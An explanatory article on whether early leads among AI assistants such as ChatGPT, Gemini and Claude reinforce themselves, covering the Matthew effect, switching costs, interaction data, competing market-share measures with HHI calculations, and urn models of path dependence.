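# Cumulative advantage among AI platforms: switching costs, user interaction data and whether early leads last

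## How an early lead can reinforce itself

Cumulative advantage means that being ahead now raises the chance of gaining more later. Sociologists first studied it in scientific careers. Economists and competition authorities now ask whether it occurs among AI assistants, general-purpose products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude that answer and act for users in conversation. An assistant that gains users early may keep them because they are used to it, because they would lose something by leaving, or because their conversations help its maker improve it. These effects differ in which users they keep and what would undo them, but they are easy to confuse because they often occur together.

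### Merton's Matthew effect and cumulative advantage

In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the American sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the process its best-known name, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew that promises more to those who have and takes from those who have not. He drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who repeatedly told her that famous scientists get too much credit for their work and unknown ones too little for work just as good. They had seen this happen when an eminent and an obscure scientist wrote a paper together, and when two such scientists independently made the same discovery.

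Merton describes how a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science rejected a paper by Lord Rayleigh when his name was missing from it, then found merit in it after learning who wrote it. The paper was the same both times, so the anecdote isolates the effect of reputation. Much of the difficulty in studying early leads among AI assistants is that the product usually changes along with its reputation, which makes their effects hard to separate.

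Merton also explained why reputation should reinforce itself. Scientists cannot read everything, so they look for cues about what to read. In a study he cites, psychologists based between 15 and 23% of their reading choices on who the authors were. Readers then give the famous author's paper more care, get more out of it, and come back to that author next time. He found the same pattern among institutions, where he called it cumulative advantage. Six American universities produced 22% of doctorates in the physical and biological sciences but 69% of the PhDs who later became laureates. Merton knew that this figure reflects both what the universities did for their students and their ability to attract the best ones.

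As the idea spread, its meaning broadened. *The Matthew effect in empirical data* (Perc, 2014) lists related concepts in other fields, such as preferential attachment in network science, where well-connected nodes acquire most of the new links. *Cumulative (Dis)Advantage and the Matthew Effect in Life-Course Analysis* (Bask and Bask, 2015) recounts that the sociologists DiPrete and Eirich reviewed the various processes that go by the name and asked for more care over method. *Do workers accumulate resources during continuous employment and lose them during unemployment* describes several mechanisms that recur in this literature. Larger initial resources may earn a higher rate of return. The effects of long exposure to a favourable condition may add up, whatever the starting point. Or one status may lead to the next, as schooling does to a job.

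All of these have counterparts among AI assistants. A larger user base might let a company improve its product faster, each month of use adds to a person's stored history, and an assistant that people use at home may spread to their workplace. These mechanisms should be considered separately, because evidence for one is not evidence for another. For instance, Willson, Shuey and Elder (2007), in *Cumulative Advantage Processes as Mechanisms of Inequality in Life Course Health*, tested for path dependence and for duration of exposure in the health of ageing Americans, and found only cautious support.

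A growing leader is not enough to show that a lead feeds itself. The book chapter *What Is the Matthew Effect?* makes this clear, perhaps without meaning to, with two bank deposits of $1,000 and $100 that each earn 10% a year. After ten years they stand at $2,594 and $259. The gap has grown from $900 to $2,335, which the chapter counts as a relative Matthew effect (an absolute one would leave the poorer saver with less than before). But the ratio is still ten to one. Put users in place of dollars and the larger product has pulled far ahead in numbers while its market share has not moved. In general, if two products start with N₁ and N₂ users and grow at yearly rates g₁ and g₂, the ratio between them after t years is

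(N₁ / N₂) × ((1 + g₁) / (1 + g₂))ᵗ

and it changes only if the rates differ. For a lead to widen the leader's share by its own force, size has to raise the growth rate. (Where chance matters, as in the urn models that statisticians use for such processes, growth in mere proportion to size can also freeze a lucky early split.)

Bask and Bask draw a related distinction. They use "cumulative advantage" for one individual's upward path and "Matthew effect" for a widening gap between individuals, and they point out that either can occur without the other. Most writers on markets use the two terms interchangeably, but the distinction is useful because a product can gain users while losing market share. ChatGPT's weekly users rose from more than 900 million in February 2026 to about 1.2 billion in December, according to Faisal (2026) in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls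 Out Dots Worldwide*. Between those dates, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reported that it had lost its majority share of the market.

Positive feedback does not continue forever, either. Merton later warned, in a passage that Bask and Bask quote, that "the extrapolation of local exponentials is notoriously misleading."

### The market for AI assistants

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it became the first assistant of its kind to be widely used by the public. Its main rivals include Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek also offer assistants.

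Most ChatGPT users pay nothing and can try a rival for free. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) describes a free tier with advertising that helps keep ChatGPT available to more than a billion people a week. The advertisements began in February 2026 and now run in 83 countries, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. Subscribers pay a monthly fee for more use or better models, so subscribing to two assistants means paying two fees. Faisal puts subscribers at about one in twelve of ChatGPT's weekly users, a count that includes business plans.

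Sales to firms and developers work differently again. A firm may buy accounts for its staff, or it may use an application programming interface (API), which lets its own software send requests to the model, and pay according to how much text the model processes. The people who use that software may never learn which model is answering them. In that case they get used to the software rather than the model, and an engineer or purchasing department decides whether to change models. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) put its enterprise business at more than 40% of revenue, so looking only at consumer loyalty would miss a large part of the market.

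### Familiarity, switching costs and interaction data

Choosing a product once can itself make a user more likely to choose it again, apart from the user's tastes. Economists call this state dependence. For example, someone who has opened the same app every morning for a year does not compare alternatives before each question. MediaPost's *OpenAI Loyalty Settles In, Reshapes Advertising, Marketing Funnel* (2026) reported that many consumers had begun to settle into routines with a preferred chatbot. This is weak evidence of state dependence, since people also settle into routines with products they would pick again after a careful comparison. OpenAI expects familiarity from use in daily life to drive adoption at work.

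A switching cost is the money, time, effort or stored information a user loses by moving to another product. For a consumer, it may be two years of conversations and the preferences an assistant has recorded. For a firm, it may be software, tests and staff training built around one company's model. The OECD says in a 2026 policy brief that security concerns could raise these costs as AI agents (assistants that carry out tasks on their own) become more deeply embedded in companies' systems. Unlike familiarity, a switching cost can hold a user who knows that the rival is better. A tool that copied everything to the rival in one click would remove much of that cost, but the user would still be in the habit of using the old product.

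Habit and switching costs help a company keep the customers it already has, but they don't help it win people who have never used an assistant. While a market is still growing fast, a rival can overtake the leader by winning new users, even if none of the leader's customers switch.

Interaction data could help a leading platform attract new users. These data record what users ask, how the model answers and how users react, for instance by rephrasing a question or giving up. *AI and the Economy* (2026) gives the usual account of the cycle: more users supply more data, the data improve the algorithms, and the better product attracts more users. This account combines two kinds of learning that the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright separate in their model of competition between firms that learn from customers. Across-user learning pools many users' data to improve the product for everyone.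 If a thousand people correct the same mistake about tax forms and the company trains the model to avoid it, a person who signs up tomorrow benefits. Within-user learning improves the product for one user, based on that user's own history. If the assistant has learned that a user writes for children and dislikes bullet points, only that user benefits, and would lose the benefit by leaving. Within-user learning therefore acts much like a switching cost, and only across-user learning gives the leader a better product to offer new users.

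*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) acknowledges that conversations can supply training data, but describes the effects of across-user learning as relatively minor compared with supply-side economies of scale. Building a model has a very high fixed cost, which a large firm can spread over more customers. The paper appeared the year after ChatGPT's launch, when far fewer people were generating data than now.

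All of this weakens if people use several assistants. Economists call using two or more competing products during the same period multi-homing, and the assistant a person uses for most tasks is their primary platform. A person with Gemini and ChatGPT on the same phone is familiar with both and has some history in each, and both companies learn from the conversations. Multi-homing also makes a lead harder to measure. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) gives a share for September far above the one in Hale's headline from June, and a count of sessions favours whichever product people open most often.

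When OpenAI, the market leader, announced $122 billion of new funding, it described a "flywheel" in which more computing power yields better models, better models yield better products, and products bring in the revenue that pays for more computing power. Interaction data are not part of that loop. OpenAI has a strong incentive to tell investors that its growth is self-sustaining, and a rival such as Google can pay for computing power with money from its other businesses. OpenAI's lead could still reinforce itself in this way. That would depend on customers staying long enough to pay, so habit and switching costs matter even if interaction data improve the model very little.

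### How learning from data differs from ordinary network effects

Commentators often call the data cycle a network effect, but the label can mislead. A product has network effects when its value to one user depends on how many others use it. The standard example, repeated in *Mechanisms of intermediary platforms* (2020), is the telephone, which is useless if nobody else has one and becomes more valuable with each person it can reach. This is a direct network effect. In an indirect one, the product's value to one group depends on the size of another, as when sellers go to eBay because the buyers are there. *Marketplace for AI Models* (2020) partly attributes to network effects both the dominance of eBay and Facebook and the failure of Google's social network, Google Plus.

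An AI assistant would answer the next question just as well if all its other users disappeared, but a telephone would be useless with nobody to call. Other people's use improves an assistant only through training, after a delay, and only if the company makes good use of the data. A rival may also find a substitute for that data, for example by paying people to write and rate answers. Users can leave an assistant on their own, whereas leaving a social network means persuading their friends to come along. Assistants do have some indirect network effects, since people who write tutorials and add-ons tend to write them for the most popular one.

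These differences suggest that data should tie a market to one firm less tightly than telephones did. *Competing Bandits* (2020) argues that a small advantage in data can still grow until its owner has most of the market. Data has diminishing returns, since the millionth example teaches a model less than the thousandth, but the paper objects that the usual reassurance drawn from this treats each firm as if it learned in isolation. In the paper's model, a firm has to experiment in order to learn, and experiments sometimes give users a worse result. Users who can go elsewhere do so, and the firm loses the data it needed to catch up. A small loss of quality can then grow until the firm has hardly any users. This result is theoretical, and how far it applies to AI assistants depends on how much a model's quality owes to data from its own users.

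### A lasting leader and a concentrated market

Whether the same firm stays ahead is a separate question from whether the market stays concentrated, though the two are often confused. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the usual measure of concentration, is the sum of the squared market shares in percent, with a maximum of 10,000. If three firms hold 60%, 20% and 20% of a market, the HHI is 3,600 + 400 + 400 = 4,400. If the leader then falls to 20% and one of the others rises to 60%, the HHI is still 4,400, because it doesn't depend on which firm holds which share. A firm with 25% of a market could also stay ahead of fifteen rivals with 5% each for decades, even though the HHI would be only 1,000.

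The market for AI models has lately looked more like the one where the leader keeps changing. The OECD tracks which models offer the best performance at a given price, and finds that a place on that frontier lasts only a few months. The number of developers reaching it rose from two to eight in three years. The OECD still calls the market highly oligopolistic, because entering it costs so much. Turnover among the top models is weak evidence about the market for assistants, because consumers may not notice or care when another company's model moves ahead.

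A lasting leader and a small number of firms also have different causes. Habit, switching costs and within-user learning attach people to a particular firm, so they help a leader stay ahead. The fixed cost of training a model keeps the number of firms small without favouring any one of them. Across-user learning, if it is strong, both helps a leader stay ahead and keeps the number of firms small.

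### Why it matters

The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, although a customer's bill may still rise because agents use so much more text per task. One would expect prices to fall while companies are still competing for customers, and switching costs intensify that competition at first. A firm has reason to charge little or nothing while people are choosing a product, and to charge more once leaving has become difficult. For free users, the change would probably mean more advertising or tighter limits.

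Cumulative advantage may let the worse product win. *Duration and Intensity of Cumulative Advantage Competitions* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2014) analyses a contest in which two competitors of unequal skill gain resources one unit at a time. Without cumulative advantage, the more skilled competitor soon prevails regardless of early luck, but with it, early luck can keep the less skilled one ahead for an extremely long time. A serious counterargument is that, if across-user learning is strong, one large pool of data may produce a better assistant than five small ones, so a more even market would give users worse answers.

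Control is harder to measure. More than a billion people a week now put questions to a product whose maker decides what it will refuse, which sources it prefers and where advertisements appear. If users can leave easily, a company that makes bad decisions will lose some of them. Governments face a similar problem. The OECD notes that American and Chinese developers build the overwhelming majority of leading models, and that countries relying on imported AI services are exposed to price rises, interruptions and export controls. It may matter little to these countries which of those developers leads.

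## Measuring how large the lead is

In 2026 ChatGPT's share of the market for AI assistants was 46% measured by users, 58% measured by people who take most of their tasks to it, and about 81% measured by sessions, the occasions when somebody opens an assistant. Analysts took all three measurements within about four months of each other, and none of them is simply wrong.

### Users, primary platforms and sessions

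The user figure comes from the analytics firm Sensor Tower, whose *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) counts unique users across each service's mobile app and website. The report put ChatGPT's share below 50% for the first time in March 2026. By the end of May, ChatGPT had 46.4% (1.1 billion monthly users), Gemini 27.7% (662 million) and Claude 10.3% (245 million), according to Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026). Dividing any of these counts by its share gives a total of about 2.4 billion. That total is presumably the sum of all the services' users, so someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini is counted twice.

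In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed about 2,000 American users in June on which assistant they used for each kind of task. ChatGPT was the primary platform for 58.2% of them, Gemini for 25.4% and Claude for 7.0%.

The session figure comes from Graphite, a marketing agency that works with data from the web analytics firm Similarweb. EconoTimes reported that in September 2026 Graphite counted 61.35 billion ChatGPT sessions out of 76 billion across six services, and that no rival reached 10%. An earlier edition of the research, *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think*, explains how sessions are counted. A website visit ends after 30 minutes without activity, or at midnight. An app session is a period of use with no fixed time limit. Someone who checks ChatGPT five times in half an hour may therefore count as five sessions in the app but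 only one on the website.

This matters because most sessions take place in apps. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), which also uses Similarweb's data, has the newest web figures. They imply that the seven largest assistants had about 10.3 billion web visits in September, so roughly 86% of Graphite's sessions must have been in apps. ChatGPT had 57.4% of the web visits that month, which means it had around 84% of the app sessions. Graphite compared Similarweb's web data with eight sites' own records and found a median correlation of 0.83 worldwide, but it could not check the app data. Graphite also discloses a financial interest in arguing that AI use is large. *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* (Southern, 2026) reports that Graphite's November update dropped a comparison between AI and search engines that it could no longer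 make reliably.

### Why the measures disagree

Light users account for much of the difference between ChatGPT's lead over Gemini in daily users and its lead in monthly users. In *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues compared the two measures using Sensor Tower's app data. On a given day in December 2025, 43.5% of ChatGPT's monthly users opened the app, compared with 17% of Gemini's. ChatGPT had about six times as many daily users as Gemini but only about two and a half times as many monthly users.

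ChatGPT also leads in time spent. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026), a summary of Sensor Tower's findings, reports about 215 minutes a month per ChatGPT user, 120 per Claude user and 100 per Gemini user. Multiplying these figures by the user counts for May gives ChatGPT roughly 71% of the minutes spent in the three products, though it has only 55% of their users.

The measures also differ when people use more than one platform, known as multi-homing. In Zou's survey, 85.7% of respondents had used ChatGPT in the past month and 77.4% had used Gemini, but more than twice as many called ChatGPT their primary platform as named Gemini. Counting users therefore overstates how much Gemini competes for people who open it only occasionally.

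Estimates of multi-homing depend on what counts as use. Four in five of Zou's respondents had tried a second assistant, and 43% had different primary platforms for different tasks. *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), the July issue of a monthly brief from the app analytics firm Apptopia, found much less multi-homing among American app users. In the second quarter, 86% used only one chatbot app, where "using" an app meant opening it at least five times in a month. When a single opening counted as use, one in five used several, according to Apptopia data that Fortune (2026) reported in February. Apptopia can't detect when someone uses one assistant on their phone and another at their desk. Zou's respondents came from a paid online survey panel and may be keener than most to try new products. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) found a much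 wider gap among all US adults in February, with 44% using ChatGPT and 24% using Gemini.

Measured shares also depend on which services are counted. By Apptopia's count, Meta AI had 17.7% of daily chatbot app users in the United States in August and Gemini had 17.2%. Without Meta AI, which Apptopia left out until July, Gemini's share would be about 21%. Momentic leaves out Meta AI because it has no separate website, and also leaves out the big Chinese-language assistants such as Doubao. A change of web address can also distort a share. When Microsoft moved its Copilot assistant to a new address in the autumn, visits to the old site fell by half in October, while total visits to the two sites did not change.

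Finally, data firms' estimates differ. Cohen and colleagues put ChatGPT at 78.5% of daily app users worldwide in December 2025, while Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) put it at 45.3% a month later. Apptopia's figure covers only the United States, but that probably explains little of the gap, since Graphite found ChatGPT's share of sessions only three points lower there than worldwide. It is safer to compare a data firm's figures with its own earlier ones than with another firm's.

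### Concentration under each measure

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index shows how much the choice of unit matters. For Sensor Tower's user shares, the three largest services contribute

46.4² + 27.7² + 10.3² = 2,153 + 767 + 106 = 3,026.

The remaining 15.6% of users adds little to the index, which would be about 3,090 if four services split them equally and 3,270 if one service had them all.

ChatGPT's 81% share of sessions adds 81² = 6,561 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Its five rivals share the other 19%, and each has less than 10%, so together they add between 72 and 181 points.

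| What is counted | Source | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any use in the past month, US, June 2026 (rescaled to total 100%) | Zou | 29.3% | 26.5% | 11.7% | 1,960 |
| Monthly users, worldwide, May 2026 | Tech Newsday | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% | about 3,090 |
| Web visits, worldwide, October 2026 | Momentic | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% | 3,970 |
| Primary platform, US, June 2026 | Zou | 58.2% | 25.4% | 7.0% | 4,100 |
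| Web and app sessions, worldwide, September 2026 | EconoTimes | about 81% | under 10% | under 10% | 6,630 to 6,740 |

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration. That number is 3.2 when market share is measured by monthly users, 2.4 by primary platform and 1.5 by sessions.

The two rows from Zou are the most informative because they describe the same people in the same month. One index is twice the other entirely because people were asked which assistant they mainly use instead of which ones they have used at all. All five figures are still above 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market in the 2023 US merger guidelines.

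### Revenue

ChatGPT's largest lead is in mobile app revenue. Cohen and colleagues estimate that it took in more than $9 million a day in December 2025. Claude's 2.5 million daily users brought in 7.6 cents each, or about $190,000 a day. Gemini had over 60 million daily users but earned about a fifth of a cent from each, or about $110,000 a day. ChatGPT therefore collected about 97% of the three products' app revenue.

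That picture has since shifted somewhat. Claude's monthly mobile revenue per American user rose from less than $0.50 in September 2025 to $2.76 in May 2026, according to Sensor Tower. In Zou's survey 34% of Claude's users were on a paid plan, about the same as ChatGPT's 32% and well above Gemini's 18%. (Google can afford to earn little from Gemini directly, because the assistant helps protect its advertising business.)

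App-store data also leaves out most of what firms and developers pay, and Anthropic depends heavily on these customers. About 45% of its revenue comes from its API (Rijo, 2026, *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*). The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's annualized revenue, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year, at about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. For Anthropic, Cohen and colleagues cite a projection of growth from about $9 billion in 2025 to $26 billion or more in 2026. Anthropic's annualized revenue by December was probably higher, because the projection covers the whole year and was made before Claude's surge in the spring. Even the projected $26 billion would put OpenAI's revenue at less than twice Anthropic's, while ChatGPT has more than four times as many users as Claude.

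The comparison is rough because Anthropic counts sales through partners in full and OpenAI does not. Axios reported in October that a widely repeated figure of $70 billion for OpenAI also included those sales in full, so the accounting method alone added $20 billion.

### Matching the measure to the question

The number of users is a sensible measure of a company's control over what people see, because even occasional users are exposed to its decisions. The primary-platform share is a better measure of habit and switching costs, because a person who opens Gemini twice a month has little to lose by giving it up.

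Session counts come closest to measuring interaction data, but they are still a crude proxy. A session may be one question about the weather or two hours of programming. Epoch AI, a research group, points out that models can process more text even when the number of sessions stays the same. The kind of task also matters. In Zou's survey, Claude was the primary platform for 33% of coding tasks, compared with 39% for ChatGPT and 15% for Gemini. If conversations about code are what improve a model's coding, ChatGPT has a much smaller advantage in useful coding data than its 81% share of sessions suggests.

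OpenAI described to investors a "flywheel" in which sales pay for computing power. Total revenue is the right measure of a lead that comes from this process, since a dollar from a software company buys as many chips as a dollar from a subscriber.

### How shares changed from 2023 to late 2026

ChatGPT's share fell on every measure, but by very different amounts. In data beginning in May 2023, Cohen and colleagues found that its share of daily app users dropped from 89% to around 79% by December 2025. Its share of web visits fell faster, from 87.2% to 68% over the year to December 2025, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's market share falls to 68 percent as Gemini closes in*. Digital Applied's *ChatGPT Drops Below 50%* (2026) reported that ChatGPT's share of users, as counted by Sensor Tower, fell 18.9 points between December 2024 and May 2026, which implies a starting share of about 65%.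 Its share of sessions fell from 89.4% in late 2025 to about 81% in September 2026, partly because Graphite added DeepSeek to its list of services in between.

The decline then stopped, at least on the web. In Momentic's series, ChatGPT's share of visits fell to a low of 53.7% in May 2026. It had recovered to 57.4% by September, then lost 0.8 points in October. Gemini peaked at 28.6% in June and had lost about four points by October. Claude rose from 2.3% in January to 11.7%. The HHI for web visits fell from about 6,350 in May 2025 to 3,840 in April 2026, then rose slightly to 3,970 by October.

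A platform's share can fall even if none of its users leave. ChatGPT's web visits fell 2%, from 6.17 billion in October 2025 to 6.05 billion a year later, while its rivals' visits doubled from 2.26 to 4.63 billion. If ChatGPT had kept every visit, its share would still have fallen from 73.1% to 57.1%. The lost visits lowered its share by only another half a point.

These are net figures, however, so they don't show how many people joined or left. ChatGPT's sessions were also largely flat from July 2025 to June 2026, even though its weekly users were increasing. The average user must have been opening it less often, either because newcomers use it lightly or because some older users had begun to do some tasks elsewhere.

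### Whether rivals expanded the market or took ChatGPT's users

*Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future* is the fullest attempt to distinguish growth in the whole market from gains that one product makes by taking users from another. Cohen and colleagues tracked downloads, users and consumer revenue for seven assistants on iPhones and Android phones worldwide, and compared the 30 days before and after each of 15 major launches. Total daily users rose every time, by 13.7% on average. They rose by 8.2% around Anthropic's release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, when ChatGPT also gained users, and by 19.1% around OpenAI's release of o3 in April 2025, when Claude also gained users. Revenue rose at every launch too, by 12% on average, but total downloads rose at only half of them. The researchers concluded that launches had expanded the market, with little sign that one product's gains came from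 another's losses.

In their long-run figures, ChatGPT's daily users rose from 122 million to 392 million while its share fell ten points from 89%. (The lower count is very unlikely to describe May 2023, since ChatGPT's first phone app came out that month.) Together with the shares, these counts imply that the whole market grew from about 137 million to 499 million daily users. ChatGPT's share fell because it won only about three quarters of that increase, less than its existing 89%.

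The launch analysis is weaker evidence. If the market grows by 10% a month regardless of launches, comparing the month after a launch with the month before will show a gain of about 10% every time. Months without a launch would help rule this out, but there were hardly any. Fifteen windows of 60 days would fill 900 of the study's roughly 975 days if they did not overlap. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge the overlap, the underlying trend and the effect of press coverage, and say that they cannot establish causation.

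A rival may have taken users from ChatGPT even if ChatGPT kept growing after the rival's launch, because ChatGPT might have grown faster without the launch. Checking this requires knowing where the rival's new users came from, which can't be worked out from the totals for each app.

In late February 2026, an agreement between OpenAI and the Pentagon set off a campaign called QuitGPT. Huang reports that American uninstalls of ChatGPT peaked at roughly 200% above the app's average in the second week of March, and that many of those who left appeared to switch to Claude. Daniel McCarthy, a researcher on *Three Strategic Bets*, interprets the episode as market expansion. He says in Robert H. Smith School of Business' *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn’t Zero-Sum* (2026) that OpenAI's active users stayed "basically flat" while Anthropic's rose steeply. But a product's user count would also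 stay flat if it had been growing and then began losing users about as fast as it gained them.

Apptopia's American figures suggest that much of Claude's growth came from other apps. Between January and April, Claude's share of daily users rose from 1.5% to 13.1% and ChatGPT's fell from 45.3% to 38.1%, while Gemini's stayed near 25%, according to Apptopia's May brief. The total number of daily users was only 3.8% higher in April than in February. Even if Claude had won all the extra users, they would explain less than 4 points of its gain of nearly 12, assuming the market changed little between January and February.

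Apptopia also tracked people who already had one assistant and downloaded another. ChatGPT users who added Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT over the next 30 days. In the three other pairings it tested, such as Grok users who added ChatGPT, people spent more time in their old app after adding the new one. These users chose to download a second app, perhaps because they had a busy month ahead, so the comparison can't show how the new app affected their use of the old one. It suggests that multi-homing takes time away from the old product in some cases but not in others.

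Market growth has also slowed since the period Cohen and colleagues studied. Apptopia found that year-over-year growth in daily app users fell every month from January through August 2026. By August, the number of daily users in the United States, excluding Copilot, was 13.9% below its May peak. On the web, ChatGPT and Claude together gained 784 million monthly visits between May and October, while the five other assistants in Momentic's count lost 467 million. Market growth can account for only about 40% of what the two gained. When most gains have to come from people who already use an assistant, habit and switching costs matter far more to a challenger than they did in 2024.

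## Testing whether the lead feeds itself or reflects a better product

ChatGPT's early lead may have helped keep it in front, or more people may have preferred it all along. Market shares could look the same in either case.

### Habit and taste in one person's choices

The same question arises for individual users. Someone who opened ChatGPT yesterday will probably open it today, perhaps out of habit and perhaps because it suits them. In *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, the economist James Heckman (1981) calls the first case true state dependence, meaning that an otherwise identical person without that past experience would now behave differently. In the second case the dependence is spurious, because past choices only reflect lasting differences between people that the researcher cannot see.

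Spurious dependence, where lasting differences between users look like habit, can be large. Suppose half of all users take 90% of their tasks to ChatGPT, the other half take 10%, and nobody forms habits. Among people who used ChatGPT for their last task, 82% will use it for the next one (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Among those who used something else, only 18% will. An analyst who pooled all users would conclude that using ChatGPT once raises the chance of using it again by 64 percentage points, when the true effect is zero.

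Heckman's remedy is to follow the same people through many choices and give each of them a separate baseline:

d(i,t) = φ(i) + δ × (number of times person i chose the product before t) + U(i,t)

Here d is 1 if person i chooses the product at time t and 0 otherwise, φ(i) is that person's own steady inclination, δ is the effect of each past choice, and U is chance. If the analyst leaves out φ(i), the estimate of δ will be too high, because people who steadily favour the product keep choosing it whether or not their past choices influence them. Heckman applied a more elaborate model to the employment of married women. He found that past work made later work more likely among women beyond their childbearing years, but that methods that did not properly account for personal differences greatly overstated the effect.

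He also found that the unmeasured influences on people's choices drift over time, which is a problem for analyses that assume each person's baseline is fixed. A user might take a programming job, open Claude every day for six months, and stop when the job ends. An analyst who assumed a fixed baseline would miss the change in that person's needs and probably mistake the six months of daily use for habit.

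The best evidence comes from events that change which assistant people use for reasons unrelated to their tastes. A phone maker could install ChatGPT on a random half of its new phones and Gemini on the rest, then make both equally easy to open on every phone after a month, and count how many people in each group use each assistant after a year. The two groups would have the same tastes on average, so any lasting difference would come from the first exposure.

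Outages offer a natural version of this experiment. If ChatGPT fails for three hours, researchers can compare people who normally use it at that time of day with people who normally use it at other times, and see whether the first group uses rivals more in the following weeks. They should count everyone in the first group, including those who waited, because the people who try a rival during an outage may already have been curious about it. A forced switch, such as an employer replacing one assistant with another, lasts longer, which gives new habits time to form. But if the employer switched because the new product was better, people may keep using it for its quality rather than out of habit.

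### What the Pólya urn can and cannot tell us

The Pólya urn is the simplest model of a whole market in which a lead affects later choices. Each ball stands for a user, and its colour for the product that user chose. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour, which represents a new user copying the choice of a randomly picked existing user. In this model, neither product is better.

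The leader's share eventually settles down, but to a level that early luck decides. If the leader starts with a users and its rival with b, the probability density of a final share x is proportional to

xᵃ⁻¹ (1 − x)ᵇ⁻¹

If the leader starts ahead 2 to 1, the density of its final share x is 2x, and the chance that it ends above half is 1 − (1/2)² = 75%. If it starts ahead 8 to 2, the density is 72x⁷(1 − x). The chance of ending at or below half is then 9(1/2)⁸ − 8(1/2)⁹ = 10/512, or about 2%, so the leader stays ahead with a probability of about 98%. Its expected final share is still the 80% it started with, so a lead of this kind tends to last but not to grow.

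The urn also shows why market history is such poor evidence. Start with one user each for products A and B. The chance that the next three newcomers choose A, A and B in that order is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. For A, B, A it is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12. Now imagine a market without any copying, where each newcomer independently chooses A with a fixed probability p. The analyst doesn't know p and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The chance of A, A, B, averaged over those values, is again 1/12, and the two models agree in the same way on every other sequence. No statistical test on one market's history can distinguish them, however long the history is. (If one person's habits grew by the same rule, even a long record of that person's choices would look like steady taste.)

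### When one product takes everything

In a more general urn, the chance of winning the next user can be any function of the current share. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) recounts that three groups arrived at this model independently. One included the economist W. Brian Arthur, who turned it into a theory of competing technologies. *Time-dependent balls and bins model with positive feedback* (2018) uses a convenient version, in which a product's chance of winning the next user is proportional to its number of users raised to a power α. The Pólya urn is the case where α = 1. The table shows how a leader that starts with 8 of 10 users fares under other values of α.

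| α | Leader's chance of winning the next user | What happens in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | Shares even out, and the two products draw level again and again |
| 0.75 | 74% | Shares even out, but one product eventually stays ahead for good |
| 1 | 80% | Shares settle at a level that early luck decides |
| 2 | 94% | One product eventually wins every new user |

The second row follows from a theorem in *Fixation of leadership in non-Markovian growth processes* (2024). If a product with j users attracts newcomers with strength F(j), one product eventually wins every new user exactly when the sum of 1/F(j) over all j is finite. One product eventually takes a permanent lead exactly when the sum of 1/F(j)² is finite, which is easier to satisfy. With F(j) = jᵅ, the first condition requires α above 1 and the second only α above 1/2. A leader can therefore lose market share the whole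 time without ever being overtaken.

Arthur's theory also has a version without exponents, which Franchini and Balzan (2022) describe in *Large Deviations Theory of Increasing Returns*. Each newcomer asks an odd number of earlier customers what they bought and follows the majority. If newcomers ask three people, a product with share x wins the next customer with probability 3x² − 2x³. That probability is 65% for a product with 60% of the market and 90% for a product with 80%, so the leader's share keeps growing until it has practically every customer. Which product becomes the leader depends partly on chance, because early random fluctuations select the outcome in such systems (Ermoliev, Arthur and Kaniovski, 1987, *Path-dependent processes and the emergence of macro-structure*).

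The value of α determines which row of the table describes AI assistants, but it can't be estimated from market shares alone. By Cohen and colleagues' counts, ChatGPT went from 122 million of 137 million daily app users to 392 million of 499 million. If all its rivals are treated as a single product, several values of α fit this change. An α of about 0.7 fits if that product was exactly as appealing as ChatGPT. An α of 1 fits if it was about 1.7 times as appealing, meaning that it would have won 1.7 new users for each one of ChatGPT's had the two been the same size. An α of 1.5 fits if it was four times as appealing. The first of these markets would drift towards equal shares, while the last could end in a monopoly. Luck is not a plausible explanation of the change, because in a Pólya urn with 137 million users, chance would move the leader's share by only a few thousandths of a percentage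 point.

### Running the same market eight times

One way to test this is to start the same market several times and see whether the same products win. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, often called the Music Lab experiment. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants could listen to a song, rate it and download it for free. A random 20% saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided the others equally among eight "worlds" and showed them how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world.

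Studies of real markets lack a measure of quality that popularity has not affected, and the group without download counts provides one. If quality alone decided success, the eight worlds would have produced the same results as that group and as one another, apart from sampling noise.

Downloads were more unequal in each of the eight worlds than in the independent group, and a song's market share differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but Salganik and colleagues found that almost any other result was possible.

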